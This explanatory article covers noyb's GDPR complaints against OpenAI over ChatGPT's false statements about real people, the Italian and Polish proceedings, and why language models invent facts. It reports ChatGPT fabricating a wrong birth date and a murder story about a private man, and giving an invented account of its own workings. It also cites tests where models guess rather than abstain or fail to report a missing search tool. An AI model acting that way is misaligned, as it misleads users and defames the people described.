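# noyb's GDPR complaints against OpenAI over false ChatGPT statements about real people

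## European data protection rules and ChatGPT before the first complaint, 2018 to early 2024

noyb (short for "none of your business") is a non-profit organisation in Vienna that brings privacy cases under European law. Its founder is Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer whose litigation over Facebook has twice led the EU's highest court to strike down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States. In April 2024 and March 2025 noyb filed two complaints against OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Both concern false statements about real people: a wrong date of birth in the first, and in the second an invented story that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his sons. noyb argues in both that OpenAI broke the rule that personal data must be accurate.

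That rule is part of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in the EU since May 2018, four and a half years before ChatGPT was released, and also applies in Norway. Before noyb filed its first complaint, the Italian regulator and a Polish researcher had asked OpenAI to correct what ChatGPT produced about people, and OpenAI's answers shaped what followed.

### What the GDPR requires

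Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The definition also covers false information, since otherwise the right to have data corrected would have nothing to apply to. The controller is the body that decides why and how personal data are processed, and it is legally responsible for the processing.

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be "accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date", and "every reasonable step must be taken" to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. The duty is not absolute, because a controller can dispute which steps are reasonable. It can also dispute whether data are inaccurate, since inaccuracy is judged "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed".

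Individuals can enforce the principle through three rights. Article 15, the right of access, lets a person demand a copy of the data held on them, along with the purposes of the processing, the recipients, and any available information about the data's source. Article 16, the right to rectification, lets a person have inaccurate data corrected "without undue delay". Article 17, the right to erasure, applies on certain grounds, such as when the processing is unlawful or the controller no longer needs the data. It has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. A controller normally has one month to respond to a request and may take two more if the request is complex.

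Someone who gets no satisfactory answer may complain to a supervisory authority under Article 77, in the country where they live or work or where the breach took place. Article 80 lets them appoint a non-profit organisation to complain for them, which is how noyb acts for individuals. Under Article 58, the authority can order a controller to grant a request, bring its processing into line with the GDPR, or rectify or erase data, and it can restrict or ban the processing. It can also impose fines, which Article 83 caps at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles or of people's rights.

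Which authority can use these powers depends on where the company is established. The GDPR has a one-stop shop so that a business active across Europe does not have to deal with some thirty national regulators. The authority in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment takes the lead in cross-border cases. People can still complain to the authority in their own country, which passes the case to the lead authority. The lead authority must circulate a draft decision, and the others, including the one that received the complaint, may object. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), made up of all the authorities, settles any remaining dispute. The one-stop shop does not cover a company with no EU establishment, even if it has appointed a representative there, so each national authority may act against it separately. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it opened ChatGPT to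 the public on 30 November 2022.

### How ChatGPT produces a sentence about a person

ChatGPT runs on a language model, a neural network that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. During training, software compares each prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to make that word more probable. OpenAI told the Italian authority that over 99% of the text for this main stage of training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a large free collection of web pages. OpenAI also said it could not exclude personal information in advance, because the model needed such information to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

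When a user asks for a person's date of birth, the model computes a probability for every possible next word, given all the words so far. The software picks a word, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. It never looks up a record of the person. If the right date occurred often in the training text, it will probably get the highest probability. If it occurred rarely or never, a wrong date probably will, and the sentence will read just the same.

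A company with a customer database can correct a wrong date of birth by editing one field in the customer's row, and every letter it sends afterwards will carry the right date. It can also print the row to answer an access request or delete it to answer an erasure request. In a language model, whatever training has left behind about a person is spread across a vast number of weights that are also used for every other subject, so there is no such field to edit.

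OpenAI relied on this difference at a hearing in Rome in April 2024, according to the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) of the Garante, Italy's supervisory authority. The company said that the model is not based on a database but consists of strings of numbers and code that tend to follow each word with the most likely next one. It also argued that personal data should count as "dematerialised" once OpenAI has broken the text into units for training. The technical description is fair, but the legal conclusion does not follow so easily, because a false date of birth on a user's screen is a statement about a person however the software produced it.

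In practice, OpenAI has had two ways to deal with a false statement. It can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on selected examples, in the hope of making the right answer more likely. Or it can add an output filter, which blocks certain answers without changing the model's weights.

### The Italian orders of March and April 2023

Italy was the first European country to apply these rules to ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a software bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry on its own initiative, and on 30 March its president issued an urgent order that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy.

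The leak prompted the Garante to act, but its objections were broader. According to *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023), the Garante found that OpenAI gave people no proper notice about the use of their data, had no valid legal basis for training on it, and did not check users' ages. It also found that ChatGPT's statements about people were not always true. In its press release, *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023), the Garante said its own tests had confirmed this, "so that inaccurate personal data are processed", but it gave no example of a false answer. noyb used the same reasoning a year later, that an untrue sentence ChatGPT produces about someone is inaccurate personal data for which OpenAI is responsible as controller.

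OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and its managers met the Garante's commissioners by video on 5 April. In letters over the next two days, the company offered to cooperate and asked them to lift the restriction. The Garante responded with a second order, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), which made nine demands. If OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April, the Garante would suspend the restriction. The third demand was for an online tool through which people could have data about them rectified if it had been "processed incorrectly in the generation of contents", or erased if the state of the art made rectification impossible. The tool had to be open at least to everyone connecting from Italy, including people who had never used ChatGPT.

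This demand matters for noyb's cases because it applied to what ChatGPT produces, whatever the training text contained, and because it accepted deletion, for the time being, where correction was not technically feasible. The right to rectification in Article 16 has no exception for technical difficulty. The Garante was setting terms for lifting an emergency ban and expressly reserved further measures, so its acceptance of deletion is weak evidence of how it would have read Article 16 in a final ruling. It also did not specify whether deletion meant removing a person from the training text, from the weights, or only from the answers that users see.

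OpenAI took the fallback of offering erasure instead of correction. In its reply of 28 April 2023, it reported a new form for objections and erasure requests. On rectification, it said only that it was continuing its research and that people could meanwhile send requests by email or through the same form. ChatGPT became available again in Italy that day, and the Garante welcomed the changes in a public statement. According to the statement's list of measures, which appears in Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia*, people could have information they considered wrong deleted, but OpenAI said it was technically unable, for now, to correct errors.

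By autumn 2023, OpenAI's position had shifted. In October the Garante asked what technical means the company had for correcting and deleting data. OpenAI answered on 20 November that it corrected inaccuracies where it could, for example by fine-tuning, and where that was not enough, it kept the person's information out of the output entirely. In the Garante's account of the answer, OpenAI gave no figure for how often corrections had worked.

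In January 2024 the Garante formally accused OpenAI of several breaches as of 30 March 2023, including a breach of the accuracy principle. The proceedings ended later that year in a fine, which has since been annulled. On accuracy, OpenAI argued that it warned users prominently about possible errors, and that studies had found fewer hallucinations (false statements that a model produces as if they were fact) in its models than in those of its main competitors. A low error rate may well help to show that a company took reasonable steps in general, but it is a much weaker answer to someone who has reported a specific error.

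### Lukasz Olejnik's complaint in Poland

One such person was Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security and privacy researcher. He asked ChatGPT for his own biography, and the answer was partly wrong. It gave a false title and date for one of his papers, and another answer credited him with several articles he had not written. The errors were minor and easy to check, which makes the case a fairly good test of whether OpenAI could correct a factual error once someone had pointed it out.

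On 27 March 2023, three days before the first Italian order, Olejnik wrote to OpenAI. He asked for all the data it held on him, including data from outside sources, for an explanation of the logic of the processing, and for a correction of the sentence about the paper. The exchange lasted until June. His lawyer, Gawronski (2023), recounts in *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* that OpenAI first treated the matter as closed because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained Olejnik's name. On 18 April, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT works by "predicting and outputting the next most likely word". It wrote that it was "unable to change the information in the statement you have flagged" but could stop ChatGPT from producing his name.

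The access request was only slightly more successful. OpenAI listed the account data that Olejnik could obtain, such as billing details, his IP address and his chat history, but did not offer a copy of any training text about him. It named publicly available material "such as the Internet" and third parties it had vetted as sources.

Maciej Gawroński filed the complaint with the Polish supervisory authority in August 2023. The Polish original, *Skarga na niezgodne z prawem przetwarzanie danych osobowych* (Gawroński, 2023), is dated 25 August, and the English version 29 August. He asked the authority to open proceedings and to make OpenAI honour the rights of access and rectification and hand over its data protection impact assessment, the document in which a controller weighs the risks of its processing.

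On rectification, he conceded that the accuracy principle is not absolute and that a controller need not search for errors, but argued that it must act on the ones people report. He considered blocking a name to be a restriction of processing, which Olejnik had never requested and which left the inaccurate data uncorrected. Since OpenAI could evidently block answers, he argued, it could also build a module that checked them against a database of corrected facts and fixed them before users saw them. If OpenAI thought this impossible, he argued, it should have consulted the regulators.

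The proposed module could plausibly handle a known error in a known sentence. Its task is harder when the same error can appear in many wordings, or when the model later produces a new error about the same person. Gawronski's argument about the name block was stronger, since the block also hides whatever ChatGPT gets right, which is a real drawback for someone with a public career.

The complaint is weaker where it relies on ChatGPT's account of its own workings. Olejnik had asked ChatGPT how it knew that he was male, and it answered that it had analysed photos and biographies. Gawronski cited this answer as a description of the actual process, but a language model generates such an answer in the same way as it generates a biography, so it is poor evidence of what the software did.

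According to the Garante, OpenAI said at the April 2024 hearing in Rome that between November 2022 and March 2023 it had received no complaints and no requests from people exercising their rights. This seems to conflict with Olejnik's request, which was emailed on 27 March 2023, though OpenAI may have meant only requests from Italy.

The Polish authority announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2023 and said it would put questions to the company, according to Reuters' *Poland investigates OpenAI over privacy concerns*. No later step is confirmed, and it is unclear whether the authority had decided the case by December 2026.

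### OpenAI's Irish company

Gawronski had filed in Warsaw even though OpenAI already had a company in Ireland. He relied on a January 2019 decision in which the French authority fined Google directly, without going through Ireland, because Google's Irish subsidiary had no power to decide the purposes and means of the processing in question. Gawronski argued that the one-stop shop did not apply to OpenAI either, because its American company had developed ChatGPT and made the decisions about it.

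OpenAI had been preparing to use the one-stop shop since early 2023. It told the Garante that it was about to set up OpenAI Ireland Ltd when it learned of the March data leak, and that it formally created the company a few days later. It reported the leak to the Irish supervisory authority, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), on 23 March and assumed that the DPC would inform the other authorities. The Garante considered that OpenAI should have notified it directly, because OpenAI had no EU establishment on the day of the leak.

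OpenAI opened a Dublin office in September 2023. It then emailed its users to say that OpenAI Ireland would become the controller for people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and Switzerland, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny*. The change took effect on 15 February 2024. The Irish law firm William Fry says in *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB* that OpenAI established the company that day, but by OpenAI's own account the company was already nearly a year old and only its role changed. From 15 February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was OpenAI's lead authority for cross-border cases, while other authorities kept the investigations they had already opened.

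This meant that the DPC in Dublin would probably decide any complaint about accuracy. OpenAI told the Garante that it would take the matter up with the DPC if the accuracy of its models needed further attention. ITPro noted that many people regard the DPC as slow and too lenient towards large technology companies. Olejnik told ITPro that a local office would make contact with regulators easier, but that the American headquarters was still "making the actual substantial decisions about the designs". If he was right, the French reasoning about Google might still apply to OpenAI after 15 February 2024, and a national authority could have grounds to keep a case rather than pass it to the DPC.

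## The April 2024 complaint over a wrong date of birth

noyb built its first complaint against OpenAI on a single fact, the date of birth of a public figure. It withheld his name, but Meyer (2024), in *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI’s ‘hallucinations’*, reported that Max Schrems had confirmed he was the complainant himself. He had asked ChatGPT for his birthday and repeatedly got a wrong answer, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024).

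According to the complaint, Schrems's real date of birth was not available online. Some press reports wrongly said the opposite. CryptoRank, for example, wrote that the date was "readily available online". The complaint is the better source, and it is consistent with noyb's press release, in which noyb said ChatGPT should have told users it lacked the data. The difference matters because a date that nobody has published was probably missing from the training text too.

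### OpenAI's answers and noyb's replies

Schrems wrote to OpenAI on 4 December 2023, asking for access to his data and erasure of the false date of birth. OpenAI replied on 7 February 2024, and noyb filed the complaint with the DSB, the Austrian supervisory authority, on 29 April. In its case log, noyb (2024) listed the American company OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the controller. Both letters predate 15 February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish company became the controller for Europe.

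OpenAI mainly answered that it could not stop ChatGPT from giving the false date to users who asked for it. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) also quotes the company as arguing that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". noyb replied that a controller cannot excuse itself by pointing to its own software. Its lawyer Maartje de Graaf said that "technology has to follow the legal requirements", and noyb argued that it is unlawful to process personal data with software that cannot comply with the accuracy principle.

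OpenAI said its output filter could only remove the birth date by blocking everything about Schrems. noyb took this as an admission that the company could not correct one false statement. OpenAI added that a complete block would harm the public's right to be informed about a public figure. That objection is reasonable, but Schrems had asked for the removal of one false date, in which the public has no obvious interest. The two interests conflicted only because the filter could not block the date alone, and in noyb's view the law makes OpenAI responsible for the consequences of that limitation.

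OpenAI's reply to the access request covered only account data and disclosed nothing about training data, sources or recipients. De Graaf answered that a company can clearly keep records of the text it trains on and so have some idea of its sources. She was probably right about the text, but it is much harder to disclose what the model's weights contain about one person. A company can at least question its own model and report the answers. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) did something similar from outside the companies, auditing eight language models for the personal data they associate with people.

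noyb pleaded breaches of Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle; Article 15, the right of access; and Article 12(3), which sets the one-month deadline for answering requests. It asked the DSB to

- investigate OpenAI's processing and the measures it takes to keep personal data accurate,
- order OpenAI to comply with the access request,
- order it to bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and
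- impose a fine.

Article 16, the right to rectification, appears only in the press release, which makes sense because Schrems had asked for erasure. To have the date rectified, he would have had to give OpenAI his real date of birth, and ChatGPT might then have given it to anyone who asked. The choice has a drawback, though, because OpenAI can argue about which steps are reasonable under Article 5(1)(d) but not under Article 16.

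### Why a language model invents birthdays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most precise explanation of such errors in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper written largely by OpenAI staff. In their opening example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Adam Kalai's day and month of birth, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

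Their argument starts from an easier task than writing, which is sorting sentences into valid ones and errors. Suppose that half the sentences in a pile are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. A language model can do the sorting, since it gives every sentence a probability: count a sentence as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write badly:

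$$\text{err} \geq 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$\text{err}$ is the share of errors in what the model writes, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of sentences it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous sentences. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is how far the model's probabilities for the sentences above the threshold are from their actual frequency. The main stage of training tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with badly calibrated probabilities predicts text less well.

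A model can learn to tell correct spellings from wrong ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, the model can tell the right date from a wrong one little better than chance, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is close to one half. Each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. The formula then gives an error rate close to 100%.

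For a mixture of well-known and obscure facts, the researchers derive a second bound from the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If the training text has $N$ examples, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{err} \geq \text{sr} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $|E|$ is now the number of wrong answers to each question. Suppose that 20% of birthday facts appear once and that there are a billion examples. The second term is 2/364, or about 0.5%, and the third is also about 0.5%. The model will therefore get at least 19% of birthdays wrong, less whatever $\delta$ comes to. Kalai and colleagues ignore the small terms and call it 20%. Kalai and Vempala had published an earlier form of the result, without questions or "I don't know" answers, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

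Facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even though a model could memorise them, because they indicate how many other facts are missing. Alan Turing found that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear once, about a fifth of similar questions will be about people whose birthday is not in the text.

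If the complaint is right, ChatGPT's training text had nothing that pointed to Schrems's correct date of birth. It would have included plenty about him and many sentences giving other people's birthdays, so the model could easily write a fluent sentence stating his. A guess at the day and month would be right once in 365 tries, and less often with the year included. An honest reply to his question about the source of the false date might then have been that there was no source.

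That is the most likely explanation, but the false date could also belong to someone else or come from a page that was wrong. *FactNet* (2026) tested the 2024 model GPT-4o and others on facts from a large database. Among the false answers, 34% confused related entities with similar names and 28% substituted one date for another, such as a death date for a birth date.

A chatbot could still avoid giving false birthdays. The bounds apply to a model after the main stage of training, and the developer trains it further before release. At that stage it could learn to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade their models discourages this. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit. On a test that gives no credit, a guessed birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average and "I don't know"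 scores zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would score about −0.99 on average, and a model tuned for high scores would do better to abstain.

OpenAI's models show the effect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the research, compares two of them on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
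|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores higher than the other model, even though it gives almost three times as many false answers. In the same summary, OpenAI rejected the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, "because language models can abstain when uncertain". As a claim about language models in general, this is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI told Schrems nineteen months earlier, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI could have fixed the particular model that ChatGPT used in early 2024.

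### What each method of correction can do

**Output filters** drew public attention in late 2024, when users found that ChatGPT stopped responding whenever certain names came up. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber, David Mayer and Guido Scorza, who was a member of the Garante's board. Hood, an Australian mayor, was probably the first person whose name was filtered. Fortune (2023) reported that ChatGPT had named him among the people found guilty in a bribery case, although his lawyers said he was the one who had reported the bribes.

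The filter was blunt, as OpenAI had told Schrems it would be. 404 Media found that typing any of three of these names anywhere in a conversation ended it with an error message, and that "David Mayer" did so even when spelled backwards. It was unclear which David Mayer the filter was for. OpenAI later said that one of its tools had flagged that name by mistake, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Willison (2024) noted that the block affected only the ChatGPT apps. Software that used OpenAI's models directly could still produce the names, so the models had not changed.

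OpenAI could have tried a narrower filter that blocked every birth date for Schrems, perhaps with a second language model to recognise the different ways of stating one. Blocking a single wrong date would have done little, because the model could produce any of the other 363 wrong dates next time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that deleting one output does not rectify a model that repeats the error on the next prompt. A filter on every date would have missed some wordings and needed to tell him apart from any namesakes, but it would have met most of his request while leaving the rest of his biography available. This is where OpenAI's claim of impossibility looks weakest to me.

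Fine-tuning and model editing change the model's weights. Editing adjusts only the weights that most influence a particular statement. Either method can make a model complete "Max Schrems was born on" with a chosen date, but the change may not carry over to questions about his age or questions in another language, and it can disrupt answers on other subjects. Kalai and colleagues cite work by Gekhman and others in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced hallucinations and later increased them. Both methods also need the correct date, which Schrems had good reason not to supply. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that the right to rectification presumes a specific, traceable item, which generated text seldom has.

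Training a new model on corrected text may not fix false statements either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) checked public training datasets against official corrections, including 3,847 to EU legal acts, and found that errors remained long after their publishers had corrected them. In Schrems's case, there may have been no faulty text to correct.

**Unlearning** is further training that aims to make a model lose particular information. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) points out that someone must first work out which facts about the person the model has memorised. Unlearning therefore suits a true fact that a person wants removed, but it is a poor fit for an invented birthday, because the model has no memorised date to lose. Sparse data about a person can also lead a model to invent attributes, so removing more of what it has learned about Schrems could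 leave it with more to guess.

**Training to abstain** fits his case much better, since the right answer to his question was "I don't know". The evidence that it can work is fairly good. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on about 200 invented species names and explicitly allowed them to answer "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for the worst model. A public figure is a harder case than an invented microbe, because the model has learned a lot about him and must separate that from what merely sounds right.

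Abstaining also withholds some correct answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models answer each of 4,326 questions twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. All four models gave fewer false answers, but also fewer correct ones. The method would catch a model that gives a different birthday each time but miss one that repeats the same wrong date.

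Web search adds web pages to the text from which the model writes its answer, without changing the model's weights. It helps a great deal with published facts. On FActScore, one of OpenAI's tests, in which models write short biographies, seven models had hallucination rates from 3.7% to 37.7% without search, according to OpenAI's chart *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*. With search, five of them had rates between 1.0% and 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The best of them, gpt-5-thinking, went from 3.7% to 1.0%.

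Search cannot find a date that nobody has published. Kalai and colleagues give "unlisted birthdays" as an example of questions that will stay unanswerable, so the model still has to abstain after an unsuccessful search. It also has to report when it could not search. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed to report the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

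### How often models are wrong about people

Hallucination rates depend heavily on whom the questions are about and whether the model can search. Blockchain.News' *PersonQA Benchmark Reveals Increasing Hallucination Rates in OpenAI Models* (2026) gives rates for three now-old models on PersonQA, an OpenAI test of questions about people: 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. In *FactNet*, GPT-4o without search answered 31.7% of English questions about relations between people and organisations wrongly and declined only 2.5%. The much lower FActScore rates for the GPT-5 models come from biographies of people with Wikipedia articles, so they probably understate the problem for people about whom little is online.

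OpenAI reports no separate rate for statements about people for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. It did run a test closer to Schrems's complaint, using conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model and checking whether the new model repeated it. Astra was "significantly less likely" to do so than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is progress on reported errors in general, but it doesn't show whether ChatGPT will repeat a particular false birth date that someone has reported.

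OpenAI still makes no such promise. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), updated on 24 August, lets people ask the company to correct or remove false statements about them, and OpenAI will consider each request in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models".

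## The 2025 Norwegian complaint and the transfer of both cases to Ireland

According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority (DSB) attempted conciliation on 23 May 2024, after Schrems's complaint that April. The DSB said that if this failed, it would send the complaint to Ireland, where it considered OpenAI to have its main establishment. noyb had asked the DSB not to apply the one-stop shop, and on 13 June the DSB asked noyb to clarify that request.

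On 22 June OpenAI sent Schrems a further reply to his access request, which noyb thought was still incomplete. A month later the DSB sent noyb a notice on settlement, apparently because it thought the new reply might have resolved the matter, and gave it two weeks to object. On the same day it barred noyb from inspecting a letter from OpenAI to the DSB, although it had already sent noyb the whole letter. On 2 August it confirmed that the letter was not confidential after all. noyb responded to the settlement notice on 5 August, the last day allowed.

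On 6 September the DSB concluded that Austria was not solely responsible for the case. The next log entry is from 20 January 2025, when the DPC, the Irish authority, moved the complaint to one of its complaint-handling units. Nearly nine months had passed since the filing, and the log contained no ruling on whether the false birth date broke the accuracy principle.

### The Holmen complaint

On 20 March 2025, noyb filed its second complaint with Datatilsynet, the Norwegian supervisory authority. (noyb numbered the complaint C096, but its website lists the case as C097.) The complainant, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, comes from Trondheim and has three sons. He is not a public figure, and nobody has ever accused him of a crime.

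In August 2024, Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb's *Complaint* (2025) reproduces the answer, which described him as the father of two boys, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. ChatGPT added that a court had convicted him of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, that he had received Norway's maximum sentence of 21 years, and that the case had shocked the nation.

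ChatGPT invented all of this, but it correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children, and the age gap between the two sons in the story was close to a real one. noyb argued that these details made the answer more dangerous because they tied the story to an identifiable man. Holmen said he was most scared that someone could read it and believe it. The complaint doesn't allege that anyone else had seen the answer, only that it could harm him if it spread in his community. The lack of such an allegation would probably matter in a defamation suit, but the accuracy principle does not depend on publication or proven harm.

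Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a "template-answer". noyb then asked Datatilsynet to

- order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune its model so that it produces accurate results about Holmen,
- restrict the processing of his data while the investigation lasts, and
- impose a fine.

noyb pleaded only Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, and left out the access claim that it had made for Schrems. Holmen's case looks fairly easy to remedy, because a model that simply answered that it knew nothing about him would meet his main concern. OpenAI also could not plausibly argue, as it had with Schrems, that blocking everything about him would deprive the public of information. But noyb did not ask for an output filter. It asked for fine-tuning, which is a less reliable way to suppress a particular falsehood, because it objects to companies hiding false data from users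 while still processing them internally.

### Where the murder story may have come from

The public evidence of ChatGPT's answer is a screenshot. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reported that noyb had not published the rest of the chat, which included an earlier question about Holmen's brother and other exchanges. noyb told the BBC that Holmen had made several searches that day, that ChatGPT had produced "multiple different stories that were all incorrect", and that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer about his children.

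If Holmen had mentioned Trondheim or his sons earlier in the conversation, the model could have included those details in the story. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory function, which carries information from one chat to another, was off, but that does not rule out details from earlier in the same chat.

Chance could also explain some of the correct details, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and a story about a father who kills his children has to include some number of children. Holmen suspects that ChatGPT had real information about him. Confusion with a namesake seems less likely, because noyb searched newspaper archives and found nothing connecting his name with a murder. The complaint includes a permanent link to the conversation, so the regulators should at least be able to check whether he had supplied the details himself.

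The Decoder could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or with four other companies' chatbots. This is weak evidence against Holmen's account, because ChatGPT had changed by then, the other chatbots run on different models, and a model that picks words partly at random may not produce the same story twice. noyb said it had reproduced the answer in other accounts but shared no evidence.

Under any of these explanations, the answer would still be false and still be about Holmen, so they matter less for whether the data were inaccurate than for which steps were reasonable. OpenAI could hardly have anticipated a story that appeared once, after an unusual series of questions, but it would be much harder to excuse one that came up whenever a stranger typed in Holmen's name.

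By the time noyb filed, ChatGPT searched the web when users asked about a person, and it had stopped calling Holmen a murderer. noyb acknowledged this in the complaint and in its public statement, *AI hallucinations* (2025). It argued that the false data might still be in the model, since OpenAI trains on users' conversations by default, and that only retraining the whole model could remove the data for certain. This is partly right, since the older model could presumably still invent something similar with search turned off. But a model can invent a story without having stored it. The story itself would be in the weights only if OpenAI had trained on Holmen's chat, which is possible but noyb has not shown it.

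OpenAI told the BBC that it was still reviewing the complaint and that the complaint concerned a version of ChatGPT "which has since been enhanced with online search capabilities". It pointed The Decoder to the web page where people can request corrections or deletions. The addition of search is relevant to what a regulator should order now, but it does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law in August 2024, which is what a fine would be for.

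Datatilsynet sent noyb updates on 22 April and 9 May 2025. According to noyb's log, the DPC had become the lead authority by 30 June, so the Norwegian case was transferred to Ireland in a little over three months.

### noyb's argument against Irish jurisdiction

noyb had tried to prevent this. It named only the American company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, as the respondent, and spent about a third of the complaint arguing that Datatilsynet should decide the case itself.

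noyb's main argument was that American companies make the decisions about the processing in question, the language model, which they run under the control of an American non-profit. The Dublin office was in a shared building that offers reduced rent to new businesses. noyb found 22 employees there on LinkedIn, most of them in sales and customer support, and concluded that the office was "probably just a pro forma office" meant to bring OpenAI under a regulator that noyb considers inactive. Olejnik's complaint in Poland had relied on the same reasoning, which the French authority had used against Google.

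LinkedIn profiles show what employees do, so they are some evidence that nobody in Dublin was designing models in early 2025, but they can't establish which company formally decides how OpenAI uses Europeans' data. The DPC could find that out by asking for board minutes and contracts.

noyb's fallback was that even if the Irish company made some decisions, it would only be a joint controller, and a person may choose which joint controller to complain about. The difficulty is that this would let any complainant avoid the one-stop shop by leaving the European subsidiary out of the complaint. The rule would then mean little for companies with a parent outside the EU.

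noyb cited *Google Spain* to show that the two companies' activities belong together. In that 2014 judgment, the EU's highest court held that a search engine's processing was "inextricably linked" to the activities of its local advertising subsidiary. The comparison may well help OpenAI more than noyb. The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing includes processing in the context of the activities of a controller's single EU establishment that substantially affects people in several countries. If the Dublin sales team is tied to ChatGPT as closely as noyb suggests, it looks like such an establishment, and Article 56 does not expressly require a single establishment to make the decisions.

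noyb also pointed out that the Garante had opened an inquiry into OpenAI's video generator Sora in March 2024 without applying the one-stop shop. By the time noyb made this argument it was out of date. In its decision of 2 November 2024, the Garante had accepted that the one-stop shop applied to OpenAI from 15 February 2024 and that the DPC was the lead authority.

Finally, noyb argued that Datatilsynet was competent because Holmen is Norwegian and the answer was about Norway. The GDPR has an exception for complaints that substantially affect people in only one country, though noyb did not cite it. The murder story arguably fits this exception, but an order to fine-tune a model used across Europe fits it much less well.

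### The Italian fine and its annulment

The Garante's decision, number 755, was the main test of which regulator may act against OpenAI. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Garante kept jurisdiction over the breaches it considered finished before 15 February 2024, such as OpenAI's failure to notify it of the March 2023 data leak and the lack of age checks, and sent the DPC what it considered still open.

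The Garante sent the DPC the question of accuracy, among other matters. It reasoned that the legal question was "far from resolved" (in translation) and that OpenAI was still developing its countermeasures, so the alleged breach was a continuing one. It therefore lacked the power to decide the point and transferred the file. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) lists Article 5(1)(d) among the provisions that the Garante found OpenAI had violated, but the Garante's own list of established breaches does not include it. The DPC received an Italian file on the accuracy of ChatGPT in general, along with noyb's two complaints about particular people.

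OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled it. The judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante was not competent, and did not examine the others, so the judgment does not address whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR.

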